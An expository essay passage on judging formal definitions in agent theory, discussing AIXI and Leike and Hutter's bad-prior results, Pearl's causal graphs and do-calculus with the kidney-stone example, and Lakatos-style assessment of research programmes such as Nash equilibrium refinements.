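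Some defenders change how they measure fine-tuning. One measure, explained in *The LHC has ruled out Supersymmetry -- really?* (2025), requires only that no single term in the formula for the Z boson's mass be much larger than the result. The partners that must be light under this measure are hard for the collider to detect. Others say the original forecast was never strict. *The Intrinsic and Extrinsic Hierarchy Problems* (2025) calls it "more a hope rather than a rigorous theorem". On this account, the forecast of about 1,000 GeV was the mass at which physicists would start to feel uneasy about the tuning. The mass at which the tuning would be plainly unacceptable might be a thousand times higher, far beyond the collider's reach.

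That is logically fair, and the collider has not refuted supersymmetry. But a principle whose threshold can move a thousandfold gives little guidance about where to look, and people had taken it as practical advice to look near 1,000 GeV.

### Simplicity as a guard against overfitting

Simplicity is better justified when fitting a theory to data. Suppose someone measures a cyclist's distance after 0, 1, 2 and 3 minutes and gets 0, 110, 190 and 310 metres. The best straight line misses most of the points slightly and predicts about 510 metres after 5 minutes. A cubic curve goes through all four points exactly but predicts 950 metres, because it has fitted the measurement errors as well as the motion.

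A counting argument explains why simple theories are safer. A computer has fewer than 2⁵⁰ programs shorter than 50 bits, and a thousand coin flips can come out in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways. The chance that any of those short programs prints the result is therefore less than 2⁻⁹⁵⁰. So if a short program does reproduce a thousand bits of data, the data almost certainly contain a real pattern. The argument works because there are too few short programs for one to be likely to fit the data by luck, so it doesn't need to assume that nature is simple.

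The argument requires choosing the programming language before seeing the data. Otherwise one can add an instruction that prints exactly those data, making the program one instruction long. A short formula or a small number of parameters can also mislead. The curve y = sin(ax) has only one parameter, a, yet one can choose its value to produce any pattern of positive and negative values at suitably spaced points.

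The length of the shortest program that produces some data depends on the programming language, but only up to a fixed amount. If a translator from one language to another takes 300 bits, translating adds at most 300 bits to any program. For very long data, 300 bits hardly matter. But a definition in agent theory is often only a line or two long, so the choice of vocabulary may decide which of two rival definitions is shorter. That supports Carnap's decision to use simplicity only as a tie-breaker.

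Solomonoff induction, which gives more probability to the output of short programs, also depends on the choice of universal machine, the idealized computer that runs the programs. According to *Solomonoff induction* (2026), changing the machine can change the probability of a given sequence by any factor. The effect on prediction is limited, though. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that changing the machine alters only the constants in an average guarantee, and these constants don't grow with the number of predictions.

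### AIXI

AIXI is the best test in agent theory of how far elegance can be trusted. Marcus Hutter built it by joining Solomonoff induction to the theory of choosing actions for the sake of later rewards. At each step t the agent takes an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₜ. Write h for a complete history of actions and percepts up to the last step m. AIXI chooses

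aₜ = argmax Σ max Σ … max Σ (rₜ + … + rₘ) × w(h), where w(h) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)).

- **p** is a program that stands for a possible environment. It reads the agent's actions and prints percepts, and ℓ(p) is its length in bits.
- **w(h)** adds up 2^(−ℓ(p)) over every program that would have printed the percepts in h in response to the actions in h. Programs that contradict what the agent has already seen therefore drop out.
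- **rₜ + … + rₘ** is the reward from now until the last step.
- **Each max** covers the agent's possible actions at one step, and **each Σ before w(h)** covers the percepts that might follow. The agent assumes it will also choose well later.
- **argmax** picks the action now that gives the largest total.

Suppose only two programs fit the history so far. The first is 100 bits long, and in it the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives 0. The second is 102 bits long, and in it the left button gives 0 and the right button gives 3. The shorter program has four times the weight, so left scores 4 × 1, right scores 1 × 3, and AIXI presses left.

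No computer can do this calculation exactly, but the definition seems elegant in all three senses. It assumes little except that some program can generate the environment, it fits on one line, and there appears to be nothing to tune. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) called the theory "parameter-free" and gave what he considered strong arguments that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". He thought the only significant arbitrary choice was how far ahead the agent looks, but the equation also depends on the choice of universal machine that runs the programs.

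### What Leike and Hutter proved

Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that every policy is Pareto optimal when the class contains all computable environments. This is the empty result on AIXI that the emptiness check would catch, and the proof is short:

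1. Suppose that some policy is not Pareto optimal. Then a rival does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere.
2. The rival must act differently after some history. Take the first point where the two part ways with an effect on reward.
3. Construct an environment that replays that history, then pays the maximum reward for ever if the agent takes the original policy's action, and nothing for ever if it doesn't.
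4. A short program can run this environment, since it only has to store one finite history and one action. The rival does worse in it, which contradicts step 1.

The trick resembles constructing a utility function to fit the twitching robot. Hutter correctly presented Pareto optimality as only a necessary condition for an optimal agent, but because every policy meets that condition, it is no evidence for AIXI.

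Their other main result concerns the universal machine. Take any computable policy, such as never moving. Leike and Hutter construct an environment that behaves normally while the agent stays still but gives no further reward once it moves. They then choose a universal machine that assigns this environment a probability of about 99% and leaves the remaining 1% to the usual mixture of all environments. The resulting prior is still universal, because every computable environment has some probability. If the largest possible reward counts as 1, moving is worth at most about 0.01, so AIXI stays still as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. It also never finds out whether moving would really end its rewards, because an agent that doesn't move gets the same percepts under both hypotheses.

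The unlucky machine can be similar to an ordinary one. By Leike and Hutter's bounds, it needs only 7 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. When the task is only to predict a sequence, those 7 bits lead to a limited number of extra mistakes, because the predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed. But an agent that never tries an action doesn't find out what that action would have led to. With an unlucky machine, AIXI can end up predicting only one bit in three correctly, while coin-flipping gets one in two. This can't happen if AIXI maximizes only the next reward.

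The same dependence affects a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007, which averages an agent's reward over all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) correctly notes that AIXI is by definition the upper bound on this measure. AIXI is defined to maximize that weighted average, so its top score only restates the definition. If the measure and the agent use different machines, AIXI can score close to the minimum, and with a suitable machine an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a relative theory, dependent on the choice of machine.

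### Replies and repairs

In defense of AIXI, *responses to all criticisms of aixi* argues that the choice of machine encodes prior knowledge, so it's no surprise that the choice matters. It adds that an agent that believes an experiment will probably be catastrophic is right not to try it, and that its developers can correct its beliefs by showing it a suitable history. Both points are reasonable, but accepting them means giving up the claim that the theory has no parameters.

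Commenters in the discussion *aixi can be arbitrarily bad* suggested that any ordinary programming language would avoid the problem, since Leike and Hutter had to design their machine to cause it. They may well be right, though nobody there had a proof. One participant proposed forcing the agent to explore early in its learning. Another asked what would happen if its prior favoured a world just like ours except that blowing up the sun has wonderful results, a belief that no safe training could refute.

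Some failures are not specific to AIXI. Hutter gives an example of two environments in which the first action that leads to heaven in one leads to hell in the other. No policy does well in both, so it would be unfair to demand one. He therefore proposed a weaker standard, that the proportion of wrong decisions should tend to zero, and claimed that AIXI meets it for every problem "of relevance". He admitted that he included the qualifier in case strange environments spoiled the claim. Lakatos described this way of protecting a claim from counterexamples. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) reports Laurent Orseau's later proof that AIXI fails to meet a related standard. Any agent that simply acts on a fixed prior over all computable environments also fails to meet it.

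The repairs make the agent explore more than would be optimal under its prior. In Thompson sampling, the agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were real, and then picks again. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) lists Thompson sampling among the remedies for a bad prior. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent that explores more when it expects to learn more. In every computable environment, its performance approaches the best possible from the situation it has reached, provided that it looks only a limited distance ahead.

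Because the agent is judged only from the situation it has reached, one that falls into an inescapable pit counts as optimal if nothing it can do there makes any difference. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) shows that an agent certain to approach optimal behaviour in every computable environment must keep exploring and, under an assumption about the danger of the real environment, will eventually destroy or disable itself. So the guarantee that removes the dependence on the machine may be one that nobody should want.

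Another approach is to look for a natural universal machine. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another, but proved that no stable weighting exists. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proposes putting a prior over the machines. Its results show that if the prior includes every universal machine, the class of predictors is the same as before. Somebody also still has to choose the weights.

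The work on AIXI showed that a preference for short programs is enough for a system that only predicts, within limits that can be stated exactly, but not for one that has to act in order to learn. This is an insight, though not the one the AIXI equation seemed to suggest.

### Shimi's advice

Shimi, who warned against rushing into formal definitions, also warns against judging them by a mathematician's standards. By elegance he means doing much with little and avoiding clutter. He has nothing against an elegant definition, but if it loses a crucial detail of the concept, he prefers the accurate one. The elegant version can still serve as a simplified model, as long as people remember what it leaves out. AIXI is useful in this way if people remember that it depends on the choice of universal machine.

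He has found that good formal work on agents mostly needs only elementary mathematics, such as graphs, probability distributions and a little geometry and analysis. He names one possible exception, infra-Bayesianism, which uses measure theory and functional analysis to describe agents whose models are too crude to contain the real environment. Even there, he suspects simpler mathematics might have worked. He also thinks newcomers put themselves off by assuming they need the most general theorems.

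Turing's machines and Shannon's entropy fit Shimi's claim, but as in physics, a few remembered successes can't establish a success rate. Elementary definitions may also be common because most researchers know elementary mathematics. Shimi adds that advanced mathematics can be crucial for studying a definition once it exists. He compares this to number theory, where proving simple statements about whole numbers may require complex analysis. AIXI's equation contains only sums, maxima and powers of 2, but the proof of how badly it can behave came fifteen years after Hutter's first paper on it.

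## Causal graphs: every check applied to a success

Causation once looked as hard to define exactly as agency does now. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that nobody sees one billiard ball make another move. We see one movement regularly follow the other, and habit leads us to think that the first causes the second. Bertrand Russell observed in 1912 that physicists had stopped looking for causes, since an astronomer can calculate a planet's past positions as easily as its future ones. He called the law of causality "a relic of a bygone age". Karl Pearson, a founder of modern statistics, thought that correlation should replace causation.

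Most statisticians followed Pearson. In 1981 Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick considered explaining a statistical puzzle in causal terms but decided against it, because the concept of causation, "although widely used, does not seem to be well defined". The computer scientist Judea Pearl quotes them in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl 2013) and adds that statisticians then had no way to write down even the fact that a treatment doesn't change a patient's gender. Conditional probabilities can't express it, because gender and treatment are correlated if men are more likely than women to take the treatment.

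Anyone who wanted an exact theory could still have said that it had to let people predict the effects of their actions from data on cases where they had only watched.

### Seeing and setting

A causal graph consists of variables and arrows, with no loops. An arrow from X to Y means that X directly influences Y, and X is then a parent of Y. The probability of any combination of values is a product with one factor for each variable:

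P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ).

Suppose air pressure influences both a barometer's needle and the chance of a storm. The graph has an arrow from pressure to each, so the joint probability is P(pressure) × P(needle | pressure) × P(storm | pressure). Pressure is low on a fifth of days. Storms follow 70% of low-pressure days and 10% of others, and the needle is always right. Someone who sees the needle at "low" should expect a storm with probability 0.7.

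Someone who pushes the needle to "low" with a finger should not think a storm is any more likely than usual. Pearl writes this action as do(needle = low). To calculate its effect, we delete every arrow into the needle, drop the needle's factor from the product, and leave the other factors unchanged. The chance of a storm is then 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.22, the same as on any day. The theory's main assumption about the world is that the action doesn't change those other factors.

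### The kidney stones

Julious and Mullee (1994), in *Confounding and Simpson's paradox*, drew attention to figures that Charig and colleagues had published in 1986 on two ways of removing kidney stones. Treatment A was open surgery and treatment B was a less invasive operation. Gutmann (2025) gives the numbers of successes in a set of lecture slides:

| | Small stones | Large stones | All patients |
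|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 81 of 87 (93%) | 192 of 263 (73%) | 273 of 350 (78%) |
| Treatment B | 234 of 270 (87%) | 55 of 80 (69%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Treatment A did better than treatment B on both small and large stones, but B did better overall. This reversal, called Simpson's paradox, arises here because most patients given A had large stones, which are harder to treat.

In the causal graph, stone size influences both the choice of treatment and recovery, and treatment influences recovery. To find out what would happen if every patient had A, we delete the arrow from size to treatment. The share of small stones stays at 357 of 700, or 51%, and so do the success rates in the table. This gives

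P(recovery | do(A)) = 0.51 × 0.931 + 0.49 × 0.730 ≈ 0.83,
P(recovery | do(B)) = 0.51 × 0.867 + 0.49 × 0.688 ≈ 0.78.

Averaging over stone size in this way is called adjusting for it. Once we have adjusted, A is the better treatment.

Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, describe a case where adjusting would be a mistake. With the same numbers, suppose A and B are drugs and the columns record blood pressure at the end of the study, normal on the left and high on the right. Drug B leaves 270 of 350 patients with normal pressure, and drug A only 87. The arrow now runs from treatment to pressure and none runs into treatment, so intervening deletes no arrows. The overall figures are the right ones, and B is better. Adjusting for blood pressure would hide B's main benefit, its lowering of blood pressure.

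Both graphs fit the 700 patients perfectly, because P(z)P(x | z) and P(x)P(z | x) are equal. More data of the same kind would never distinguish them. To choose between them, someone has to know that a drug can change blood pressure and that an operation doesn't change how big the stone was beforehand.

Pearl gives a graph in which adjusting for everything that comes before the treatment also fails. Suppose rich patients are more likely to get A and to see a specialist first, seriously ill patients see a specialist whether or not they are rich, and wealth doesn't otherwise affect recovery. Among patients who saw a specialist, the poor are then sicker on average than the rich, so A looks better than it is. The comparison is fair without adjusting for specialist visits.

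Pearl's back-door criterion covers all these cases. Adjusting for a variable gives the right answer if the treatment doesn't influence that variable and if adjusting for it blocks every path between treatment and outcome that begins with an arrow into the treatment. Adjusting for a variable blocks a path if an arrow on the path points out of that variable. If two arrows on the path point into the variable, as with the visit to the specialist, it blocks the path only if we don't adjust for it.

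Pearl suggests testing the criterion with a game. A challenger programs a simulation that produces a reversal and tells an analyst the story behind it, but not the numbers. The analyst draws a graph and guesses which table to trust, and a simulated randomized trial checks the guess. This is a good check on the mathematics, but it can't show that the theory is true of hospitals, because the simulation is itself built from a causal graph.

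### What the theory excludes

A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables fits any data, because one can write any joint probability as the product that graph requires. Both graphs for the table are like this. A graph restricts what we can observe only by leaving arrows out. The barometer graph has no arrow between needle and storm, so once we know the pressure, learning the needle's position should not change the probability of a storm. Weather records could refute that prediction.

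Even a graph with every arrow implies something about what happens when somebody acts. Giving everyone A leaves 51% of patients in the left-hand column if the column variable is stone size, but 25% if it is blood pressure, and a trial would show which figure is correct.

Some consequences hold for any causal graph, even one with hidden causes. Of the 700 patients, 350 had A, and 273 of those recovered. If all 700 had had A, those 350 would have fared the same, while the other 350 might all have recovered or all have failed. Under any causal graph, the success rate if everyone had A must therefore be between 273/700 (39%) and 623/700 (89%).

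A treatment that worked only on people who chose it freely would break this limit, because imposing it on everyone would cure nobody. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell acknowledge that they assume setting a variable has no side effects, and mention a patient forced to take a drug against religious objections. A theorist could repair the graph by adding a variable for coercion. This does well on the two questions for a repair, because it predicts that patients who had no objection will respond as before.

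The theory also implies something that most people expect of causes, though nobody wrote it into the definition. If an action makes recovery more likely in every subgroup and doesn't change the subgroups' sizes, it makes recovery more likely overall. The proof just averages over the subgroups with the same weights before and after the action. Pearl thinks the reversal surprises people because they read the table as a list of effects, and effects cannot reverse like that.

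Working backwards from data to a graph is harder, because it means inferring a missing arrow from a missing correlation. Suppose a perfect thermostat supplies exactly as much heat as the cold weather takes away. The room stays at 20°, so its temperature is uncorrelated with the weather, even though the weather affects it both directly and through the heater. Researchers usually assume that influences don't cancel out in this way, an assumption called faithfulness. In standard linear models, coefficients drawn at random would cancel with probability zero, but a thermostat's settings are chosen to make the influences cancel. Faithfulness may therefore fail in any system with a good regulator.

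### Agreement with potential outcomes

Jerzy Neyman in 1923 and Donald Rubin in 1974 started without graphs. On their account each patient has one outcome that would follow A and another that would follow B, and we only ever see one of them. Write Y_A for the outcome that would follow A. Suppose that among patients with stones of the same size, the choice of treatment was unrelated to these potential outcomes. Then

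P(Y_A = 1) = Σ P(Y_A = 1 | size) P(size) = Σ P(recovery | A, size) P(size),

which is the formula we got by deleting an arrow.

Others reached the rule for deleting factors from different starting points. The epidemiologist James Robins published it in 1986 for studies of workers exposed to a hazard over many years, and the philosophers Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines gave a version in 1993, the same year as Pearl. Some of them knew one another's work, and economists had described an intervention as replacing one equation in a system as early as 1960. Still, their starting points were much further apart than those of the definitions of agency from DeepMind.

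How far the two frameworks agree depends on what one compares. *What is a good matching of probability measures?* (2025) says they can be made equivalent and differ mainly in whether the functions that produce the outcomes are assumed at the start or derived from a causal model. *A clarification on the links between potential outcomes and do-interventions* (2023) distinguishes several senses of "equivalent", and only the strongest guarantees that every quantity one calculates is the same in both.

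A causal model also obeys rules that a bare list of potential outcomes can break. Suppose drug A would bring a patient's blood pressure to normal. In a causal model, giving her A must have the same result as giving her A and also holding her pressure at normal. A list of potential outcomes could assign different results to the two, for instance because the device holding her pressure steady is harmful.

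The sharpest dispute has been over practice. Rubin defended adjusting for every variable measured before treatment, and Pearl's side answered with graphs like the one about specialists. Both frameworks can represent that case and then imply that adjusting is wrong. Rubin's advice isn't a theorem of his framework, but it may be reasonable for someone who doesn't know the graph, since later calculations suggest that the bias from adjusting is often small.

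### What the do-calculus can and can't derive

Adjusting isn't the only way to get from seeing to setting, and Pearl published a general method in 1995. His do-calculus has three rules, each with a condition that one can check on the graph after deleting certain arrows:

- Ignore an observation that carries no further information about the outcome.
- Replace setting a variable with seeing it, when every connection between the variable and the outcome runs through its effects.
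- Ignore an action that has no effect on the outcome.

For the kidney stones, ordinary probability gives P(recovery | do(A)) = Σ P(recovery | do(A), size) × P(size | do(A)). Treatment doesn't affect size, so by the third rule the last factor is P(size). Among stones of one size, treatment and recovery are linked only by the effect of treatment, so by the second rule do(A) becomes A, which gives the adjustment formula.

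The rules also handle a case where no adjustment gives the effect directly. Suppose a hidden gene, which nobody can adjust for, influences both smoking and lung cancer, and smoking causes cancer only by leaving tar in the lungs. No hidden cause distorts the effect of smoking on tar, and adjusting for smoking gives the effect of tar on cancer. Multiplying these two effects for each possible amount of tar and adding the results gives the effect of smoking on cancer. If nobody measures tar, the data fit both a model where smoking does all the harm and one where the gene does, and no method can tell from those data which is right.

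Ilya Shpitser and Pearl proved in 2006 that the three rules, together with ordinary probability, are enough to derive any effect that the graph and the observed probabilities determine. Yimin Huang and Marco Valtorta also proved this, in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (Huang and Valtorta 2012). If an effect cannot be derived this way, two models exist that give the same probabilities for everything observed but different values for the effect.

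Whatever the rules derive follows from the data and the graph, and whatever follows from them is the same in every model that fits them. The theorem shows that the rules also derive everything that is the same in every such model. So for any given graph, we can determine exactly what we can learn about an effect without experimenting, though the theorem doesn't show whether the graph is right.

Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash identified limits to this result twenty years later, in *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability* (2026). They found that nobody had defined completeness for an arbitrary problem, supplied a definition, and confirmed the 2006 results under it. They then showed that the do-calculus is not complete when the data are an arbitrary mix of partial observations and experiments. Their counterexample has four measured variables, X, W, Z and T, and one hidden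 variable. The available data cover only the pairs X and Z, X and T, and Z and W. These data determine the joint probability of W and T, but no sequence of the rules derives it. Their definition forbids introducing new quantities partway through a derivation, so the do-calculus might still be complete under a less restrictive definition.

### Uses outside the original problem

Predicting the results of actions was the theory's purpose, so a judge should count only its other uses. Missing data is a better test because it involves no action. Suppose half of the people in a survey are young and earn 30,000 on average, and the other half are old and earn 50,000 on average. Every young person reports an income, but only half of the old do. The average reported income is about 36,700, while the true average is 40,000. In 2013, Karthika Mohan, Pearl and Jin Tian showed how to treat whether an answer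 is missing as another variable in the graph. Adjusting for age recovers 40,000 if the only arrow into that variable comes from age, but it fails if people hide their incomes because the incomes are high.

Elias Bareinboim and Pearl used the theory to transfer results from one population to another. In a town where 90% of the stones are large, reweighting the kidney-stone figures by stone size gives success rates of about 75% for A and 71% for B, if the town differs only in stone size. If its surgeons are also less skilled, the graph needs another arrow into recovery, and reweighting is no longer enough.

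Most of these extensions came from Pearl and his students, so they are better evidence that causal graphs had unplanned consequences than that people with no stake in them found them useful. But many epidemiologists now draw causal graphs to decide which variables to adjust for, and they would presumably stop if the graphs didn't help. In agent theory, people have used causal graphs to define intent, harm and deception, and *Discovering Agents* uses them to define agency. These definitions borrow the notation, but each still has to pass the checks separately.

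### Agents that adapt to interventions

A theorem about agents makes more use of the theory than a definition does. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that any agent that performs well under a large enough range of interventions on its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. Earlier results showed what an agent needs to know if it can rely only on causal assumptions. Neural networks can exploit many other regularities, so those results left open whether causal knowledge is necessary.

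A simplified example shows how to infer the model from the agent's choices. An agent guesses whether a lawn is wet without observing anything, and earns 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. An experimenter wants to know p, the chance that the lawn is wet if somebody turns the sprinkler on.

1. She tells the agent that with probability q she will turn the sprinkler on, and that otherwise she will dry the lawn.
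2. The lawn will then be wet with probability pq, so the best guess changes from "dry" to "wet" when pq passes ½.
3. She raises q until the guess changes. If that happens at q = 0.625, then p = 1 ÷ (2 × 0.625) = 0.8.
4. She repeats this with the sprinkler forced off. If the change now comes at 0.833, the lawn is wet 60% of the time without it, and the sprinkler influences the lawn.

If she had done the same with a warning light that the wet lawn switches on, forcing the light on or off would not have changed the guess. We can therefore tell from the choices which way the arrow points.

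If an agent may lose up to 0.1 of expected reward, the estimate of p could be anywhere from about 0.73 to 0.89, which is precise enough to detect the sprinkler's effect but not a much weaker one. Richens and Everitt prove that in general the error grows in proportion to the loss for small losses, and that the recovered graph may miss weak arrows. They also tested the method on 1,000 small simulated environments, each with two hidden variables, and compared the errors at different levels of loss.

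An agent can do well in the conditions it was trained in without having a causal model, so the theorem isn't empty. The pattern of wet lawns and lit warning lights is the same whichever causes the other, so an agent that had learned only the pattern would do badly once somebody began switching the lights on and off. For the same reason, no training method can guarantee good predictions after every such change unless the training data or some further assumption determines the direction of causation.

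The theorem relies on strong assumptions, though. The agent's decision must not affect the things its reward depends on, which rules out most of what people call acting. Richens and Everitt expect to be able to remove this condition, but their current proof relies on it. The best decision must depend on the state of the environment. The agent must handle interventions on every variable in the environment, including ones it can't see, and the variables must include all common causes. The theorem also has exceptions for finely tuned environments, such as one where a variable changes how widely an outcome varies but not its average.

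The result is partly obvious, because an agent that knows how to respond to every intervention must know something about what interventions do. It is less obvious that the agent's choices, which concern only its reward, reveal how all the variables upstream of that reward influence one another. Richens and Everitt call their result a more precise, causal version of the good regulator theorem. Like the later theorem about goals, it doesn't establish that the agent reasons with the model.

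### Objections

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright rejects the assumption that one can change one factor and leave the rest alone. Her example is a carburettor, in which the shape of a single chamber governs several relations between air, fuel and pressure, so nobody can alter one relation without altering the others. A defender of causal graphs can reply that the carburettor has fewer separate parts than the graph showed. That is true, but it means a graph is appropriate only for systems whose parts can be changed separately, and one has to establish this case by case.

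Cartwright also doubts that knowing a common cause always makes its effects independent. Suppose a factory's process produces a chemical 80% of the time, and produces a pollutant exactly when it produces the chemical. Knowing that the factory ran the process doesn't make the two independent. The usual reply is to add a variable for whether the process worked. She answers that if the process is truly a matter of chance, there may be no such intermediate event.

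The statistician Philip Dawid accepts reasoning about interventions but objects to potential outcomes. If half of the patients in a trial recover with A and half with B, the treatments may make no difference to anyone, or half of the patients may recover only with A and the rest only with B. No trial could distinguish these possibilities, because nobody can give the same patient both treatments for the first time. They differ in whether a patient who recovered with A would have recovered with B, and Dawid thinks a theory of decisions should not depend on the answer. He also warns that a graph drawn to summarize correlations has no causal meaning until someone states the assumption that its factors stay the same under intervention. He would include that assumption in the graph, as a variable that records whether anyone has intervened.

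All these accounts assume that someone has already chosen the variables. Total cholesterol is a standard example of a bad choice. Suppose one kind of cholesterol raises the risk of heart disease and another lowers it. Raising the total from 200 to 220 then helps or harms depending on which kind went up, so "the effect of total cholesterol" has no single value, and the rules don't detect this. The problem is worse for a trained neural network, because it doesn't come with a list of meaningful parts.

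### A rival starting point

Scott Garrabrant, one of the inventors of logical induction, tried to do without a fixed list of variables in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021). Garrabrant replaces the graph with a set of possible worlds written as a product of independent factors, much as each square of a chessboard combines a row and a column. A variable is any way of sorting the worlds into groups, and its history is the smallest set of factors that determines which group a world is in. One variable comes before another if its history is part of the other's, and two variables are orthogonal if their histories don't overlap. Garrabrant proves that a conditional version of orthogonality holds exactly when the variables are conditionally independent under every probability distribution on the factored set.

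Suppose a clerk copies a digit, 0 or 1, and gets it wrong 20% of the time whichever digit it is. The original is 1 in 30% of cases. With only the original and the copy as variables, an arrow in either direction fits the data. Garrabrant's method also considers a third variable, whether the two digits differ. This variable is independent of the original but not of the copy, since a copied 1 is wrong 37% of the time and a copied 0 only 10%. If the independence is no coincidence, the histories of the original and the third variable don't overlap. The copy and the third variable together determine the original, so the original's history must then lie within the copy's, which means the original came first.

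This is an attractive answer to the problem of choosing variables, but the problem remains because somebody still has to supply the set of possible worlds. The assumption about coincidence is close to faithfulness, so thermostats are likely to cause trouble here too. People who work with causal graphs also have their own ways of telling the two directions apart, by assuming that errors arise independently of the cause. The method gives an order in time, and predicting what would happen if someone changed the original takes a further step.

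### The part of the concept that was captured

Causal graphs captured what it means for setting one variable to affect another, in a system that people have already divided into parts they can change separately. Within that scope, the theory does nearly everything one could have asked for in 1981. It gives definite answers that experiments can refute, and people with different purposes arrived at the same formula.

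Causal graphs have not captured everything people mean by "cause". Philosophers and computer scientists still dispute how to identify which event caused a particular outcome, even after three versions of Halpern and Pearl's definition, all stated in terms of these models. Russell's complaint about physics also still has some force. Pearl has remarked that causation disappears from a model that includes the whole universe, because nobody is left outside it to intervene. Hume asked how anyone knows that one thing causes another, and causal graphs give a more limited answer than he wanted. They let us calculate the size of an effect from data, but only after we assume which arrows belong in the graph. Cartwright's slogan "no causes in, no causes out" describes this dependence on causal assumptions.

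## Spotting a research programme that has lost its problem

A line of research can drift away from its problem while every paper in it stays correct, so anyone deciding whether to join or fund one has to judge the whole series of papers, not only the definitions. Research on causal graphs, by contrast, has always stayed with its original problem of predicting the effects of actions from observational data.

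John von Neumann gave the classic warning in *The Mathematician* (1947). He thought that mathematical ideas mostly begin in experience, and that mathematicians then develop them largely for their beauty. This did not worry him if neighbouring subjects had closer ties to experience, or if people with exceptionally good taste were in charge. Otherwise he expected a subject to develop "along the line of least resistance" and split into many insignificant branches. He compared this to a style turning from classical to baroque, and the only remedy he knew was to go back to the source for new empirical ideas. He gave no examples of baroque mathematics because they would have been too technical.

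### Progress and degeneration

Lakatos offered a more usable criterion around 1970. He argued that the members of a research programme refuse to give up a hard core of assumptions, and adjust other assumptions when something goes wrong. The programme is progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions and some of these come true. It is degenerating if the adjustments only account for facts that other people have already found.

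In the 1840s, astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the path predicted by Newton's theory. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. This could have been as empty an excuse as monster-barring, but he calculated where the planet had to be, and in 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within one degree of that place. Le Verrier later proposed another unseen planet to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit, but astronomers searched for decades and never found it. The two proposals were equally reasonable when he made them, and only later observations showed that the first was right and the second wrong.

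A mathematical theory may predict nothing observable. For such a theory, the nearest equivalent to Newtonian mechanics predicting Neptune is solving a problem that people outside the programme already had.

### Refining Nash equilibrium

Game theory in the 1970s and 1980s is a useful case because the programme began with a real problem, and some of its sharpest critics had helped to build it. A Nash equilibrium assigns each player a strategy so that nobody could do better by changing only their own. Many games have several equilibria, some of them absurd.

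Suppose a firm is deciding whether to enter a market that another firm has to itself. If it stays out, it gets 0 and the incumbent gets 2. If it enters, the incumbent can share the market, which gives each firm 1, or start a price war, which costs each firm 1. Entering and sharing is an equilibrium. Staying out because the incumbent threatens a price war is also an equilibrium, since the incumbent never has to carry out the threat. But carrying it out would leave the incumbent with −1 instead of 1, so the entrant has no reason to believe it. In 1965 Reinhard Selten excluded such equilibria by requiring the strategies to remain an equilibrium in every self-contained later part of the game.

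In 1975 he proposed a more general test. He supposed that the players' hands sometimes tremble, so they choose every option with at least a tiny probability. A perfect equilibrium is one that the equilibria of such games approach as the trembles shrink to zero. In the following game, one player picks a row, the other picks a column, and both receive the number in the cell.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
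|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 | −9 |
| Middle | 0 | 0 | −7 |
| Bottom | −9 | −7 | −7 |

Without Bottom and Right, Middle and Centre form an equilibrium, because neither player can get more than 0 by switching alone. It isn't perfect, because Top is better than Middle if the other player might choose Left by mistake.

Putting Bottom and Right back makes Middle and Centre a perfect equilibrium, even though Bottom is never better than Middle and Right is never better than Centre. If the second player intends Centre but slips to Left and to Right with probability ε each, Top averages ε − 9ε = −8ε and Middle averages −7ε, so Middle is better. Roger Myerson published this example in 1978 along with a remedy, proper equilibrium, which requires slips that reduce a player's payoff more to be much rarer than slips that reduce it less. When the first player chooses Middle, slipping to Right lowers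 the second player's payoff by 7 and slipping to Left doesn't lower it. Left is therefore the likelier slip, and Top is better again.

In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson studied games in which players can't see everything that has happened. Suppose the entrant can build a small factory or a large one, and the incumbent learns only that it has entered. Selten's rule of 1965 doesn't remove the incumbent's empty threat of a price war here, because the incumbent's decision doesn't begin a self-contained game. In a sequential equilibrium, players must have beliefs about what they can't see and act sensibly on them. If a price war would cost the incumbent the same against either factory, sharing the market is better whatever it believes, so the threat fails.

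In 1986 Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens listed the properties that a good solution should have, and showed that no single equilibrium can have all of them in every game. They proposed stable sets of equilibria instead. A perfect equilibrium only has to survive at least one pattern of small trembles, but a stable set must have an equilibrium close to it for every pattern. Faruk Gul then found a game with a stable set that contains no sequential equilibrium. A few years later Mertens fixed this with a definition that uses homology, a part of topology.

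By then some theorists doubted the whole project of refining Nash equilibrium. In 1988 Drew Fudenberg, Kreps and David Levine pointed out that an analyst never knows a game exactly, and an equilibrium excluded in one game may be acceptable in another that is almost the same. Ken Binmore complained in 1995 that theorists had proposed so many refinements that one or another would support almost any Nash equilibrium.

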